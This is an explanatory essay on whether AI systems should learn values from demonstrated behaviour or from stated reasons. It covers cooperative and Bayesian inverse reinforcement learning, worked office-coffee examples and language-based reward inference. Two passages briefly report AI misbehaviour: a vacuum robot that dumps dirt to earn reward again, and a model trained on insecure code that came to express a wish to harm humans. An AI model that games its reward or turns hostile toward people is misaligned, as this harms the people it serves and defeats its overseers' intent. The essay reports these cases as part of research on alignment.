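# Teaching Values by Giving Reasons or by Showing Behaviour: Language, Shared Concepts and AI Alignment

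## Showing what is good and saying why

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in keeping with what people value. A system has to get those values from people, who can pass them on by acting and letting others copy or interpret what they do, or by saying what is good and why. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a group that promotes AI models and social structures to "support people in living meaningful lives", thinks the difference matters a great deal for AI. In a comment on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the Institute wrote that people "use language to sync up on what's good" through a shared language of reasons and values, and called this "very different from demonstration".

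*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a formal model, CIRL, as a definition of the alignment problem. In CIRL, a human and a robot play a game in which both are scored by the human's reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. Only the human knows this function at the start. CIRL extends inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a method for working out a reward function from observed behaviour.

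### Coffee for the boss

The Institute uses an office example to argue against learning from behaviour. Someone makes coffee to please the boss while a robot watches, or perhaps shows the robot how to make it. Pleasing the boss may matter only because of the person's current beliefs or position at work, neither of which the robot can see. The robot might conclude that the person wants coffee made, wants somebody to drink it, wants to drink it, wants the boss to drink it, or wants to be on good terms with the boss. All five explanations fit what the robot saw, but only some of them would give the person a reason to make coffee on a day when the boss is away. A one-sentence explanation from the person would remove most of the ambiguity.

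The Institute sees this as a general fault of revealed preference, the practice of inferring what people want from what they choose. Choices reflect habit and pressure from others as well as what people find meaningful. The comment adds that people's welfare is interdependent, so one cannot, for instance, work out the good of a couple by assessing each partner separately and combining the results. People also change. A robot that fits itself closely to someone's current goals will misjudge what that person wants once they revise a belief or grow, and it would probably have to observe an infeasible number of such changes to predict them. The space of possible reward functions is also vast, and methods that keep a human in the loop collect little data.

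Some of these objections don't apply to CIRL. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have their own coffee example, in which they argue that efficiently brewing a cup while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it. The human should "explain" the steps and "show" where the spare coffee is, and the robot might "ask" about the button with the steam symbol. Such a robot could also ask who the coffee is for. The objection about change is more serious, because their definition makes the reward parameters "static". The human knows them from the start and nothing the robot does can change them, so an explanation can report a goal but cannot give the human grounds to reconsider it.

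The Institute also misreads the CIRL paper's term "coordination" as an allusion to the Institute's own worry. In the paper, the coordination problem arises when several pairs of strategies are equally good and the two players must settle on the same pair. A later post, *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, states the objection better. It argues that CIRL and similar approaches treat people as black boxes and rely on opaque reward functions. An explicit account of what people care about would let someone audit the target and trace unwanted behaviour to its source.

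### Three claims in one comment

The comment conflates a claim about people, one about reasons and one about machines, though each could be true even if the others were false.

The claim that people come to agree on what is good by exchanging reasons needs evidence from human life, and there are rival explanations. In *Alignment is social* (2025), Hadfield describes societies as organised around shared judgements and cooperative norms, which shape what individuals do. That fits the Institute's emphasis on the social side of values, but it does not show that people come to share these judgements through argument. They might instead learn them by noticing what people are scolded for.

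The claim is that giving a reason differs in kind from giving a demonstration. A defender of CIRL can reply that an explanation is one more act from which a listener infers what the speaker wants, so language would be a richer signal of the same sort. The Institute's answer is that a hearer can assess a reason but not a mere signal of what the speaker wants. Its longer statement, Edelman, Tan and colleagues' *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), makes this clearest with a dispute over free speech. One person holds that free speech matters because it enables truth-seeking and democratic deliberation. Another would limit harmful speech because dignity and safety come first. Each can examine the other's reason, dispute it and perhaps refine the position. A list of preferences would record only that one group ranks free speech above moderation and the other ranks them the opposite way, as if they had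 different tastes.

The comment only implies that machines could learn values in the same way. In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2022) independently reaches a related conclusion, that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. If he is right, demonstration alone will not be enough. But language may be far from enough too, since a machine that reads and writes fluently might not act on the reasons it processes. It is also possible that people settle values by argument while machines learn to behave well from plain examples.

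### The terms

A demonstration is behaviour that someone offers or observes as a guide to what should be done, as when an office worker brews a pot of coffee while a newcomer watches. An instruction tells someone what to do, with or without an explanation, such as "Have a pot ready by nine." A preference is a ranking of one option above another, with no record of why, such as the boss's choice of filter coffee over espresso.

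A norm is a rule or expectation that members of a group hold one another to. Norms can work without being written down, as Setman and Kelly (2020) observe. In many offices, for example, there is an unwritten norm that whoever finishes the coffee makes the next pot. Setman and Kelly's own examples range from the ban on theft to how close one may stand to someone in conversation.

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and uses as a criterion in choosing. Someone who makes coffee for visitors because hospitality matters to them is acting on a value. An employee who makes it to win the boss's favour may also have a value in mind, perhaps their family's security, but making coffee is only a means to it.

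A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or a judgement. If a visitor has been travelling since five in the morning, that is a reason to offer them a cup of coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an act, from motivating reasons, for which a person acts. In its example, a finance minister taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it and may also be the minister's reason for doing so. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit, which is no reason for her, as minister, to do it. The tax looks the same from outside in both cases, so an observer has the same difficulty as the robot with the coffee. Reasons can also compete. If a joke is funny but will embarrass someone, there is a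 reason to tell it and a reason not to, and a person who deliberates well takes account of both.

A shared reason is one that several people can recognise as applying to all of them and can cite to one another. In an office, "The machine leaks if you overfill it" is a shared reason, unlike "I want the boss to like me".

People give many of their reasons using normative concepts, which express what is good, right, owed or fitting. A thick concept is a normative concept that also describes. If you call a colleague selfish for draining the pot, you criticise him and also give a fair idea of the sort of thing he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts words like "selfish", "kind", "tactful" and "cruel" with thin ones like "right", "bad" and "ought", which evaluate but describe little.

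### How a language model learns

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts how documents such as books, news articles and forum threads continue, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual continuation more probable. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that continuing a worked answer to 347 × 28 requires an understanding of multiplication. Developers then train the model further on example conversations that show the wanted behaviour, which is called fine-tuning on demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the procedure makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people or an AI model comparing answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. Anthropic's *Claude's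 new constitution* explains that Claude models write training conversations and rank possible responses using a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, to produce a long chain of thought before they respond.

### What the data contain and how the learner uses them

Training data can contain acts (a transcript of an assistant helping well), verdicts (answer A is better than answer B) or reasons (a page on why flattery harms people). The learner may copy the data, infer something that lies behind it, or be persuaded by it, and the kind of data does not determine which. For example, a learner may infer a goal from acts rather than copy them, or copy reasons without being persuaded by them.

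Developers usually train a model to copy demonstrations, and base rewards on verdicts and automatic checks. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) derived an explicit reward from demonstrations alone. They trained a small classifier to tell expert answers from the model's own by a few features of each response, then used the resulting reward to choose among finished answers and to train the model further. Results improved even for models already fine-tuned on demonstrations, so inferring a reward from demonstrations added something that copying them had missed.

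What a model infers from an act also depends on the setting, as with the coffee. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which training a model to write insecure code led it to express a wish to harm humans. When the researchers changed the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this broad effect. Marks and colleagues explain this by the sort of character each example implies. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious, while someone who writes one on request is following instructions.

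Statements about behaviour can change a model's behaviour too. Anthropic distinguishes training on chat transcripts from training on generated documents, which include stories and texts that discuss who Claude is. A 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues also describe, is a simple example of the effect. The experimenters trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German, though it had seen no demonstration of Pangolin doing so. This is evidence that descriptions can partly replace examples, but because the sentence gives no reason for answering in German, the experiment did not test whether a justification would do more.

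Anthropic says it wants to persuade Claude. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues explain their reasoning throughout and hope for "genuine understanding and, ideally, agreement". They expect merely imposed values to crack under pressure. But this hope does not change the method. A model that predicts text about reasons is still imitating text, and it can imitate both good and bad arguments.

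A learner that had accepted a reason would apply it to new cases and give up the conclusion when the reason no longer held. If a colleague half-fills the coffee machine because it leaks, she will fill it to the top once someone mends it, but someone who only copied her habit will go on half-filling it. Learning to predict text might produce this sensitivity to reasons, since predicting text about multiplication seems to require some multiplication. We need experiments to find out whether it does so for reasons about what is good.

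Researchers and philosophers have taken four main positions on how values can be taught. Some hold that behaviour is enough, because a learner that sees enough choices in enough different circumstances can work out what people want. Others treat what people say as further evidence of those wants, often easier to gather than observations of behaviour. The Institute and the philosophers it draws on hold that values consist in reasons people can share, so a learner that can't weigh reasons hasn't learned the values. A fourth group puts practice before reasons. In its view, people learn how to act in new cases through example and correction within a community, and the reasons they give later make sense only against that background.

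## The case for learning values from behaviour

The view that behaviour is enough rests on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour so that people don't have to write one by hand. Handwritten reward functions are often faulty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. It earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. A person sweeping a floor doesn't do that, so her behaviour is evidence against that reward function.

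### From actions to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning represents a task as a set of states and a set of actions. A state is a situation, such as an empty coffee pot with the boss in the next room, and an action is something the person can do in it. The observer knows how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, but doesn't know the reward function. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) starts with a range of candidate reward functions and treats each observed action as evidence about which is right.

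For this they need to know how good each action would be under each candidate. Let Q(s, a, R) be the total reward a person can expect if she takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible afterwards, supposing that R is her reward function. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. Ramachandran and Amir then assume that better actions are exponentially more likely:

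P(a | s, R) = exp(α · Q(s, a, R)) / Z

The left side is the probability that she takes action a in state s, given R. Z is the sum of the numerator over all the actions open to her, so the probabilities add up to one. α measures how reliably she picks the better action. When α is zero, she chooses at random, and when it is large, she almost always takes the best action. If making coffee is worth one point more to her than not making it, and α is 2.2, she makes it about 90% of the time.

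Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a judgement about the candidates:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) · P(R) / P(D)

D is the record of what she did in each state. P(R) is how probable the observer thought R was beforehand, and P(D | R) is the product of the probabilities of her actions under R. P(D) is the probability of the record averaged over all the candidates, and dividing by it makes the results add up to one.

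The exponential rule is still standard, and is used, for example, in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Economists arrived at the same formula independently, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the economists' version, people always choose what is best for them at that moment, and their choices look random only because the observer can't see everything they see.

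### The coffee case in numbers

Suppose a robot is trying to work out why a person makes coffee at the office. It gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two explanations, that she wants coffee and that she wants to please the boss. When the boss is in the office, she would make coffee with probability 0.9 under either explanation. After the robot sees her make it, the probability that she wants coffee is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9), which is still 0.5, and it would remain 0.5 after a hundred such mornings.

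One day the boss is away. If she wants coffee, she will still make it with probability 0.9, but if she only wants to please the boss, the probability falls to 0.1. When she makes it, the probability that she wants coffee rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9, and a second such morning would raise it to about 0.99. The Meaning Alignment Institute is right that the original scene is ambiguous, but a change of circumstances removes most of the ambiguity without anyone having to explain. The robot does need to observe her in the new circumstances, and the right explanations must be among those it considers.

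### When the person knows that the robot is learning

Ordinary IRL assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching, while CIRL makes the robot a second player. In each round, both see the state, s, and each takes an action, aH for the human and aR for the robot. The next state and the shared payoff, R(s, aH, aR; θ), depend on both actions. The parameters θ specify what the human wants. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of θ and updates it as it watches the human.

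If the human wants coffee, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want the robot's goal to be that she gets coffee, not that it gets coffee for itself. Because the human and the robot share the payoff, she gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although neither teaching nor learning is a separate goal in the game.

A good teacher will sometimes act differently from an expert. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot at first considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would learn from this only that θ is below 0.5. It would then act on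 the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

When both play as well as possible, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. The expert does so only at exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to move around a grid with several rewarding areas. The expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest, while the teacher visited other good areas too. Across 500 random sets of reward parameters, the robot estimated the reward more accurately and performed better after the teacher's demonstrations than after the expert's. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues solved larger versions of the game in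 *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), without having to assume a fully rational human, and found that the human taught the robot in those versions too.

These strategies were calculated, not observed in people, but they show that "learning from behaviour" covers more than watching someone's habits. They also show that a robot that mistakes a lesson for ordinary expert behaviour will draw the wrong conclusion from it.

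### What acts can convey

Behaviour shows what people will give up for the things they value. A driver loses nothing by saying that she loves the coast road, but she gives up ten minutes if she takes it when another road is ten minutes faster. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, in which researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The trips reflected trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Few drivers could say how many extra minutes they would drive to avoid a steep hill, but researchers can estimate this from the routes they choose.

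Many skills are also hard to put into words. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as their example. A driver constantly balances speed, distance from other cars and choice of lane. She would struggle to write down how she trades these off, but she can still show a learner how to drive.

An inferred reward function can guide a learner in situations where it has no behaviour to copy. For this reason, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) more generalisable than copying. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with so little variation that economists could not tell directly from past data what a lower tax would do. Instead, they inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and simulated the alternatives.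 They found that a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

The observer and the observed also do not need to share any words. For example, researchers have applied IRL to mice, as Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) mention in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*.

### Learning a whole value system

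A reward function doesn't show which values went into it. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the values separately. Their method first learns what each value means in a particular setting. Experts compare pairs of action sequences by how well they serve a named value, such as comfort, and a neural network learns a reward function for that value from the comparisons. IRL then works out how much weight an individual gives each value by adjusting the weights until the predicted behaviour matches the individual's, measured by how often each action occurs in each state.

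In a test of the method, simulated firefighters in a burning high-rise weighed "professionalism", meaning sound practice, against "proximity", meaning saving as many people as possible even at great risk. The method recovered the weights they gave these two values to within about 0.002. In more than 99% of cases, it also correctly predicted which of two action sequences an agent would prefer.

The other simulation used part of Shanghai's road network, where drivers weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method reproduced the drivers' routes but sometimes got their values wrong. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the method inferred about 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads in the simulation also saved fuel, so a driver in a hurry and a driver worried about emissions tended to choose the same roads. Even so, the inferred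 weights correctly predicted 95% of this driver's preferences between randomly chosen pairs of routes.

The tests favoured the method because the agents combined their values by a weighted sum, as the method assumes, and the learner had access to their full decision rules rather than a sample of their trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that everyone in a society understands each value in roughly the same way. People had named the values before learning began, so the values were not learned from behaviour alone.

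### Many rewards, one behaviour

The Shanghai result is an example of what Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called degeneracy. A large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. *Learning from humans*, published in The Gradient, explains that this set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every way of acting equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. This heuristic rules out the zero reward but may not pick the true reward function.

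Rawat and Rust set out exactly how much remains open under the exponential rule when the observer knows everything except the rewards. If r is the true reward function, the behaviour fits equally well with any function of the form

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over the states the action may lead to, and h is any function that gives each state a number. The added terms work like a loan that the person receives on entering a state and repays with interest on leaving it, so they never give her a reason to choose differently. If the world changes so that the same actions lead to different states, the added terms no longer cancel out, and the best action under r can differ from the best action under r′.

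A learner that stays in the same world can do well without finding the expert's reward function. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's own unknown standard, even if it never finds that function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that all the plausible reward functions may lead to the same outcome in a given application. A navigation app can choose the right road without determining whether a driver wants to save time or fuel, if one road saves both. If she switched to an electric car, the app would need to determine which she wanted, because the same road might no longer serve both aims.

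More varied evidence helps predict behaviour in a changed world. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two environments can identify her rewards up to a constant, provided actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. The morning without the boss is a small example, because coffee can no longer please the boss. Economists often assume instead that they know the reward for one action, such as doing nothing, in every state. If they are wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but may mispredict what people will do when circumstances change.

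### Telling wants from mistakes

Varied evidence helps only if the observer knows how well the person turns her wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which includes all her rationality and biases. Together they produce her policy, π = p(R), which is what she would do in every state. An observer who doesn't know p sees only π, which many pairs of p and R could produce. Someone who wants coffee and acts sensibly behaves just like someone who hates coffee and always does what is worst for her, or someone who wants nothing and acts from a fixed habit.

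The earlier calculation fails if the person might be making coffee out of habit. Suppose the robot adds habit as a third explanation, gives each explanation a probability of one third, and expects a habitual coffee-maker to make coffee with probability 0.9 whether or not the boss is there. After the morning without the boss, wanting coffee and habit each have a probability of about 0.47, and pleasing the boss has 0.05. More such mornings would make pleasing the boss very unlikely but leave the other two equally probable. A new situation, such as the arrival of a tea urn in the office, might distinguish between these two. But for any behaviour in any number of situations, one can define a planner that would produce it from any reward function.

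Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate it. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes little more than two minus signs, so the explanation in which the person wants the opposite of what she really wants is about as simple as the true one. They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation that she acts purely from habit is probably simpler than the true one. The true explanation must also contain the details of her biases, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.

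They conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which it can't get from observation alone. People often agree when they judge one another's wants and lapses, so they must share such assumptions. Behaviour is therefore not enough for an observer with no assumptions at all, but it could still be enough for one that starts with a decent picture of human beings. Programmers could supply that picture from psychology, and language models may be another source of it.

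Standard IRL assumes that people look indefinitely far ahead. Kim and colleagues drew on psychology to build a version in which people look only a limited number of steps ahead, and the number varies with the situation. They tested it on 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. The share of actions predicted correctly rose from 55% to 65% for crossing and from 63% to 72% for overtaking. This is real progress in predicting people, but the inferred rewards were consistent with those from the standard method, so the gain came mainly from a better account of how people plan. The study also had no independent record of what the participants wanted.

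False beliefs can also mislead an observer. *Data for IRL* gives the example of a person who takes the long way round because she doesn't know about a shortcut. An observer who assumes she knows about it may conclude that she likes something along the longer route. Social norms and temptation can mislead an observer too, since people follow rules they don't care about and give in to desires they would rather not have. A commenter on the post considered poor planning and false beliefs the main obstacles to IRL, perhaps serious enough to rule it out as an approach to alignment.

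### People who change and people who care about each other

Ramachandran and Amir assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same over time, and CIRL treats θ as fixed. But an observer could keep collecting data and give more weight to recent behaviour, much as *Data for IRL* recommends a continuous stream of new demonstrations. The post also suggests using what the system has learned about other people as a starting point for each new person. That partly answers the Institute's worry that a robot would have to watch infeasibly many moments of growth, because the robot could learn how people tend to change by observing thousands of lives rather than one.

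It would still be hard to tell whether a change in someone's preferences was growth or damage. One person gives up coffee because she has learned that it harms her heart, and another because her colleagues mocked her for drinking it. Their later behaviour may be identical. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI system overrides people's preferences when it pushes them into situations where their choices serve their own reward functions very badly. Applying this test requires knowing their reward functions, which are in doubt.

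Interdependence is less of a problem than the Institute suggests, at least mathematically. A reward function can include someone else's welfare, and two people's welfare can depend on each other and still have definite values. Suppose each partner's welfare is their own enjoyment plus half of the other's welfare. If a concert gives one partner 3 points of enjoyment and the other none, the first partner's welfare is 4 (3 plus half of 2) and the second's is 2 (0 plus half of 4).

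Learning rewards from behaviour becomes difficult when a robot has to weigh one person against another. Doubling every number in someone's reward function leaves her best actions unchanged. This is harmless while the robot serves only her, but if the robot adds up two people's rewards, the doubling doubles her influence on the total. The exponential rule doesn't determine the scale of her rewards, because doubling them and halving α gives exactly the same probabilities. A robot therefore can't work out how much each person should count by observing them separately. The Institute would start from a social welfare function, which scores outcomes for everyone together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of groups with competing aims to later research.

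### Why comparisons are silent too

Developers of language models rely heavily on preference comparisons. The usual model of such choices, named after Bradley and Terry, is the exponential rule with only two options:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two options. Comparisons can cover cases that demonstrations miss. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that someone who always chooses option a never reveals whether she prefers b or c, but an interviewer can ask her. For language-model training, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* proposes demonstrations as a replacement for preference data, which can be noisy and expensive and can raise privacy concerns.

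A comparison shows which option a person prefers but not why. If the office worker is asked whether she would rather make the coffee or leave the pot empty while the boss is in, she picks the coffee under either explanation, so the robot's probabilities stay at 0.5. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that, for several kinds of task, even perfectly consistent answers can fail to determine the reward function. For example, adding one point per step to the reward changes no comparison between sequences of equal length, but in a task that ends when the robot succeeds, it may give the robot a reason to delay finishing.

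An interviewer could ask about the coffee again with the boss away, and the answer would be as informative as the act. But the interviewer would only think to ask this if they already suspected that the boss mattered. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learned more by asking their experts which route was better for comfort, rather than simply which was better. Their question already included part of the reason.

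## The case for treating language as evidence about what people want

Asking a person what she wants is often quicker than watching her. Many researchers in the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tradition accept this but see no need for a separate theory of language. They treat a sentence as another action a person chooses, so a learner can infer what she wants from it just as it would from seeing her make a pot of coffee.

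### One formula for acts and words

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) generalised this view in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They model every signal from a person as a choice from a set of options. If an interviewer asks a driver to compare two routes, the set contains those two routes. If someone demonstrates a task, the set contains every way they could have done it. Switching a robot off is also a choice, because the person could have left it running.

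A reward function scores behaviour, so a robot can't use it to score a sentence directly. Jeon and colleagues therefore add a grounding function, ψ, which translates each option into the robot behaviour it stands for. The probability that the person picks option c is then

P(c | R) = exp(α · R(ψ(c))) / Z

This applies the exponential rule from IRL, with α and Z as before, to the behaviour that an option stands for. If an option stands for several behaviours, the robot uses their average reward.

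| Signal | What the person chooses from | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every way of doing the task | The behaviour she shows |
| Comparison | The two behaviours on offer | The one she picks |
| Correction | Every push she could give the robot's arm | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Stopping there or carrying on |
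| Sentence | Every instruction she could have given | Any behaviour that fits the words |

The robot can learn from the options she rejects as well as the one she chooses. It could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but if she had wanted that, she would have told it to stand still. Since the formula includes the sentences she didn't use, the robot can infer that she wants it to go somewhere and stay dry on the way. Philosophers and linguists call this pragmatic reasoning. Jeon and colleagues point out that, for language, their formula is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of how listeners work out what speakers mean.

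The formula also lets a robot combine signals. If each signal depends only on the reward function and not on the other signals, the robot can multiply their probabilities. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the best signal to request early on, when the robot knew little, and that comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. The kind of signal a person chooses is also informative. If she switches the robot off when she could have nudged its arm, she probably thought a nudge wouldn't be enough. A simulated robot that took this into account learned more, but it drew badly wrong conclusions when the person hadn't weighed one kind of signal against another.

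Words therefore fit into the same formula as acts, but applying it to them may not be easy. Everything peculiar to language is contained in ψ, so the robot must already know which behaviours a sentence allows before it can use the formula. That is manageable for "Avoid the rug", since the robot can list the routes that miss the rug, but much harder for "Be tactful". Jeon and colleagues call this a key difficulty.

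### One sentence about the boss

The example of the office worker who makes coffee while the boss is in can show how much a sentence adds. After the first pot, the robot still assigns a probability of 0.5 to her wanting coffee and 0.5 to her wanting to please the boss. She then says, "I only make it for the boss." Suppose the other thing she might have said is "I'd make it anyway."

The two sentences imply different behaviour only on mornings when the boss is away. In the earlier example, making coffee on such a morning scored one point more than not making it if she wanted coffee, and one point less if she only wanted to please the boss. If she has one such morning in mind and α is 2.2, she picks the sentence that matches her wants with probability 0.9. Hearing "I only make it for the boss" therefore raises the probability that she only wants to please the boss from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 +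 0.05), or 0.9.

The robot gained exactly as much from watching her on one morning without the boss, but it had to wait for that morning, while she could say the sentence on the first day.

A sentence can also cover many mornings. If she chooses her words with two boss-free mornings in mind, she would lose two points by saying the wrong sentence, and the probability rises to about 0.99, as it would after two demonstrations. On these assumptions, a sentence gives as much evidence as one demonstration for each morning it covers. But the evidence from one sentence is limited, because people misspeak and robots mishear. If the robot ends up with the wrong sentence one time in twenty, a single sentence can't raise the probability from 0.5 to more than 0.95.

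She might also be too embarrassed to admit that she is trying to please the boss. Suppose that a worker with that motive admits it 30% of the time and otherwise says she wants coffee, while a worker who does want coffee says she is trying to please the boss only 3% of the time. Hearing her say she is trying to please the boss raises the probability that this is her motive to 0.91, whereas hearing her say she wants coffee raises the probability that she does to only 0.58.

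A listener can learn from people who aren't frank, but only if it knows roughly how frank they are. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about separating wants from mistakes also applies to speech, because talking is behaviour. Someone who wants coffee and says so can sound the same as someone who wants to please the boss but always hides it by claiming to want coffee.

### Instructions and descriptions

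*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studies what a person should say to a learner that will act on her behalf, using an imaginary mushroom forager and a guide. Hadfield-Menell, who also worked on CIRL, co-wrote the paper.

Each mushroom's value depends on its colour and texture. Green adds 2 points, red adds nothing and blue takes away 2. Spots add 1, a solid surface adds nothing and stripes take away 1. A spotted green mushroom is worth 3 and a striped blue one −3. The forager doesn't know these values and picks one mushroom from each patch of three. The guide knows the values but can see only the first patch.

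The guide may give an instruction, which names a mushroom to pick, or a description, which gives the value of one feature. A forager who takes words literally follows an instruction if the named mushroom is available and otherwise picks at random. After a description, the forager estimates each mushroom's value, treating the features the guide didn't mention as unknown.

Sumers and colleagues score an utterance, u, by how well the forager does after hearing it:

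U(u) = (1/H) · U_now(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U_later(u)

H is the horizon, the number of patches the forager visits after hearing the advice. U_now is the expected reward in the patch the guide can see, and U_later is the average over patches that might come later. The guide chooses among utterances by the exponential rule, so better advice is more likely.

Suppose the first patch holds a spotted red mushroom, a striped red one and a solid blue one, worth 1, −1 and −2. The instruction "Take the spotted red one" earns 1 point there, but an average of 0.25 in later patches, because two-thirds of them have no spotted red mushroom. The description "Green is worth 2" doesn't help in the first patch, which has no green mushrooms, so the forager picks at random and loses an average of 0.67. In each later patch, the description earns about 1.28 on average. The instruction is therefore better if the forager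 visits only the first patch, but over four patches the description earns an average of 0.79 per patch and the instruction 0.44.

When Sumers and colleagues simulated the guide in all 84 possible patches, they found the same pattern. Instructions are better for a closely supervised learner, and descriptions are better for one that has to act independently. In the office, "Have a pot ready by nine" is enough for a robot with one job this morning. A robot that will run the kitchen for a month would do better with "The boss can't stand stale coffee."

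A description is closer to a reason than an instruction is, because a learner can apply the description to cases the speaker never saw. But a description such as "Green is worth 2" only states a value, without giving the forager any grounds for accepting it or anything to dispute.

### Working out why someone chose those words

If Alice says she ate some of the cookies, Bob will assume that she didn't eat them all. "Some" is literally true even if she finished the box, but in that case she would have said "all". Sumers and colleagues use this example to explain the pragmatic listener, which reasons about why the speaker chose one utterance over another:

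P(w | u, s, H) ∝ P(u | w, s, H) · P(w)

Here w is the list of feature values, s is the patch that the guide can see, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(w) is how likely the listener thought those values were before the guide spoke. P(u | w, s, H) is how likely the guide would be to say u if those values were correct. This is Bayes' rule again, with words in place of the coffee-maker's actions.

The listener usually doesn't know H, so it considers several horizons and weighs them by how well they fit the guide's words. An instruction suggests that the guide is thinking only of this patch, while a description suggests that the advice is meant to last. "Take the spotted red one" and "Spots are worth 1" may lead to the same choice today, but the second makes the listener much surer that spots are good elsewhere.

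To test the model, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online to act as guides and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists by choosing an instruction or a description from menus, and knew whether each tourist would visit zero, one or three more patches. All but three guides used both forms. As the model predicts, the guides favoured instructions for tourists who would visit only the visible patch and descriptions for the others.

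The researchers then gave the 2,772 utterances to several simulated listeners and measured how many points each listener would earn in an average future patch, where the best possible score was 1.75. A literal listener earned 0.79. A pragmatic listener that knew the horizon earned 0.93, and one that had to infer it earned 0.94. Listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned less than either of these, at 0.83 and 0.91. The small advantage of inferring the horizon over knowing it suggests people didn't follow the model exactly.

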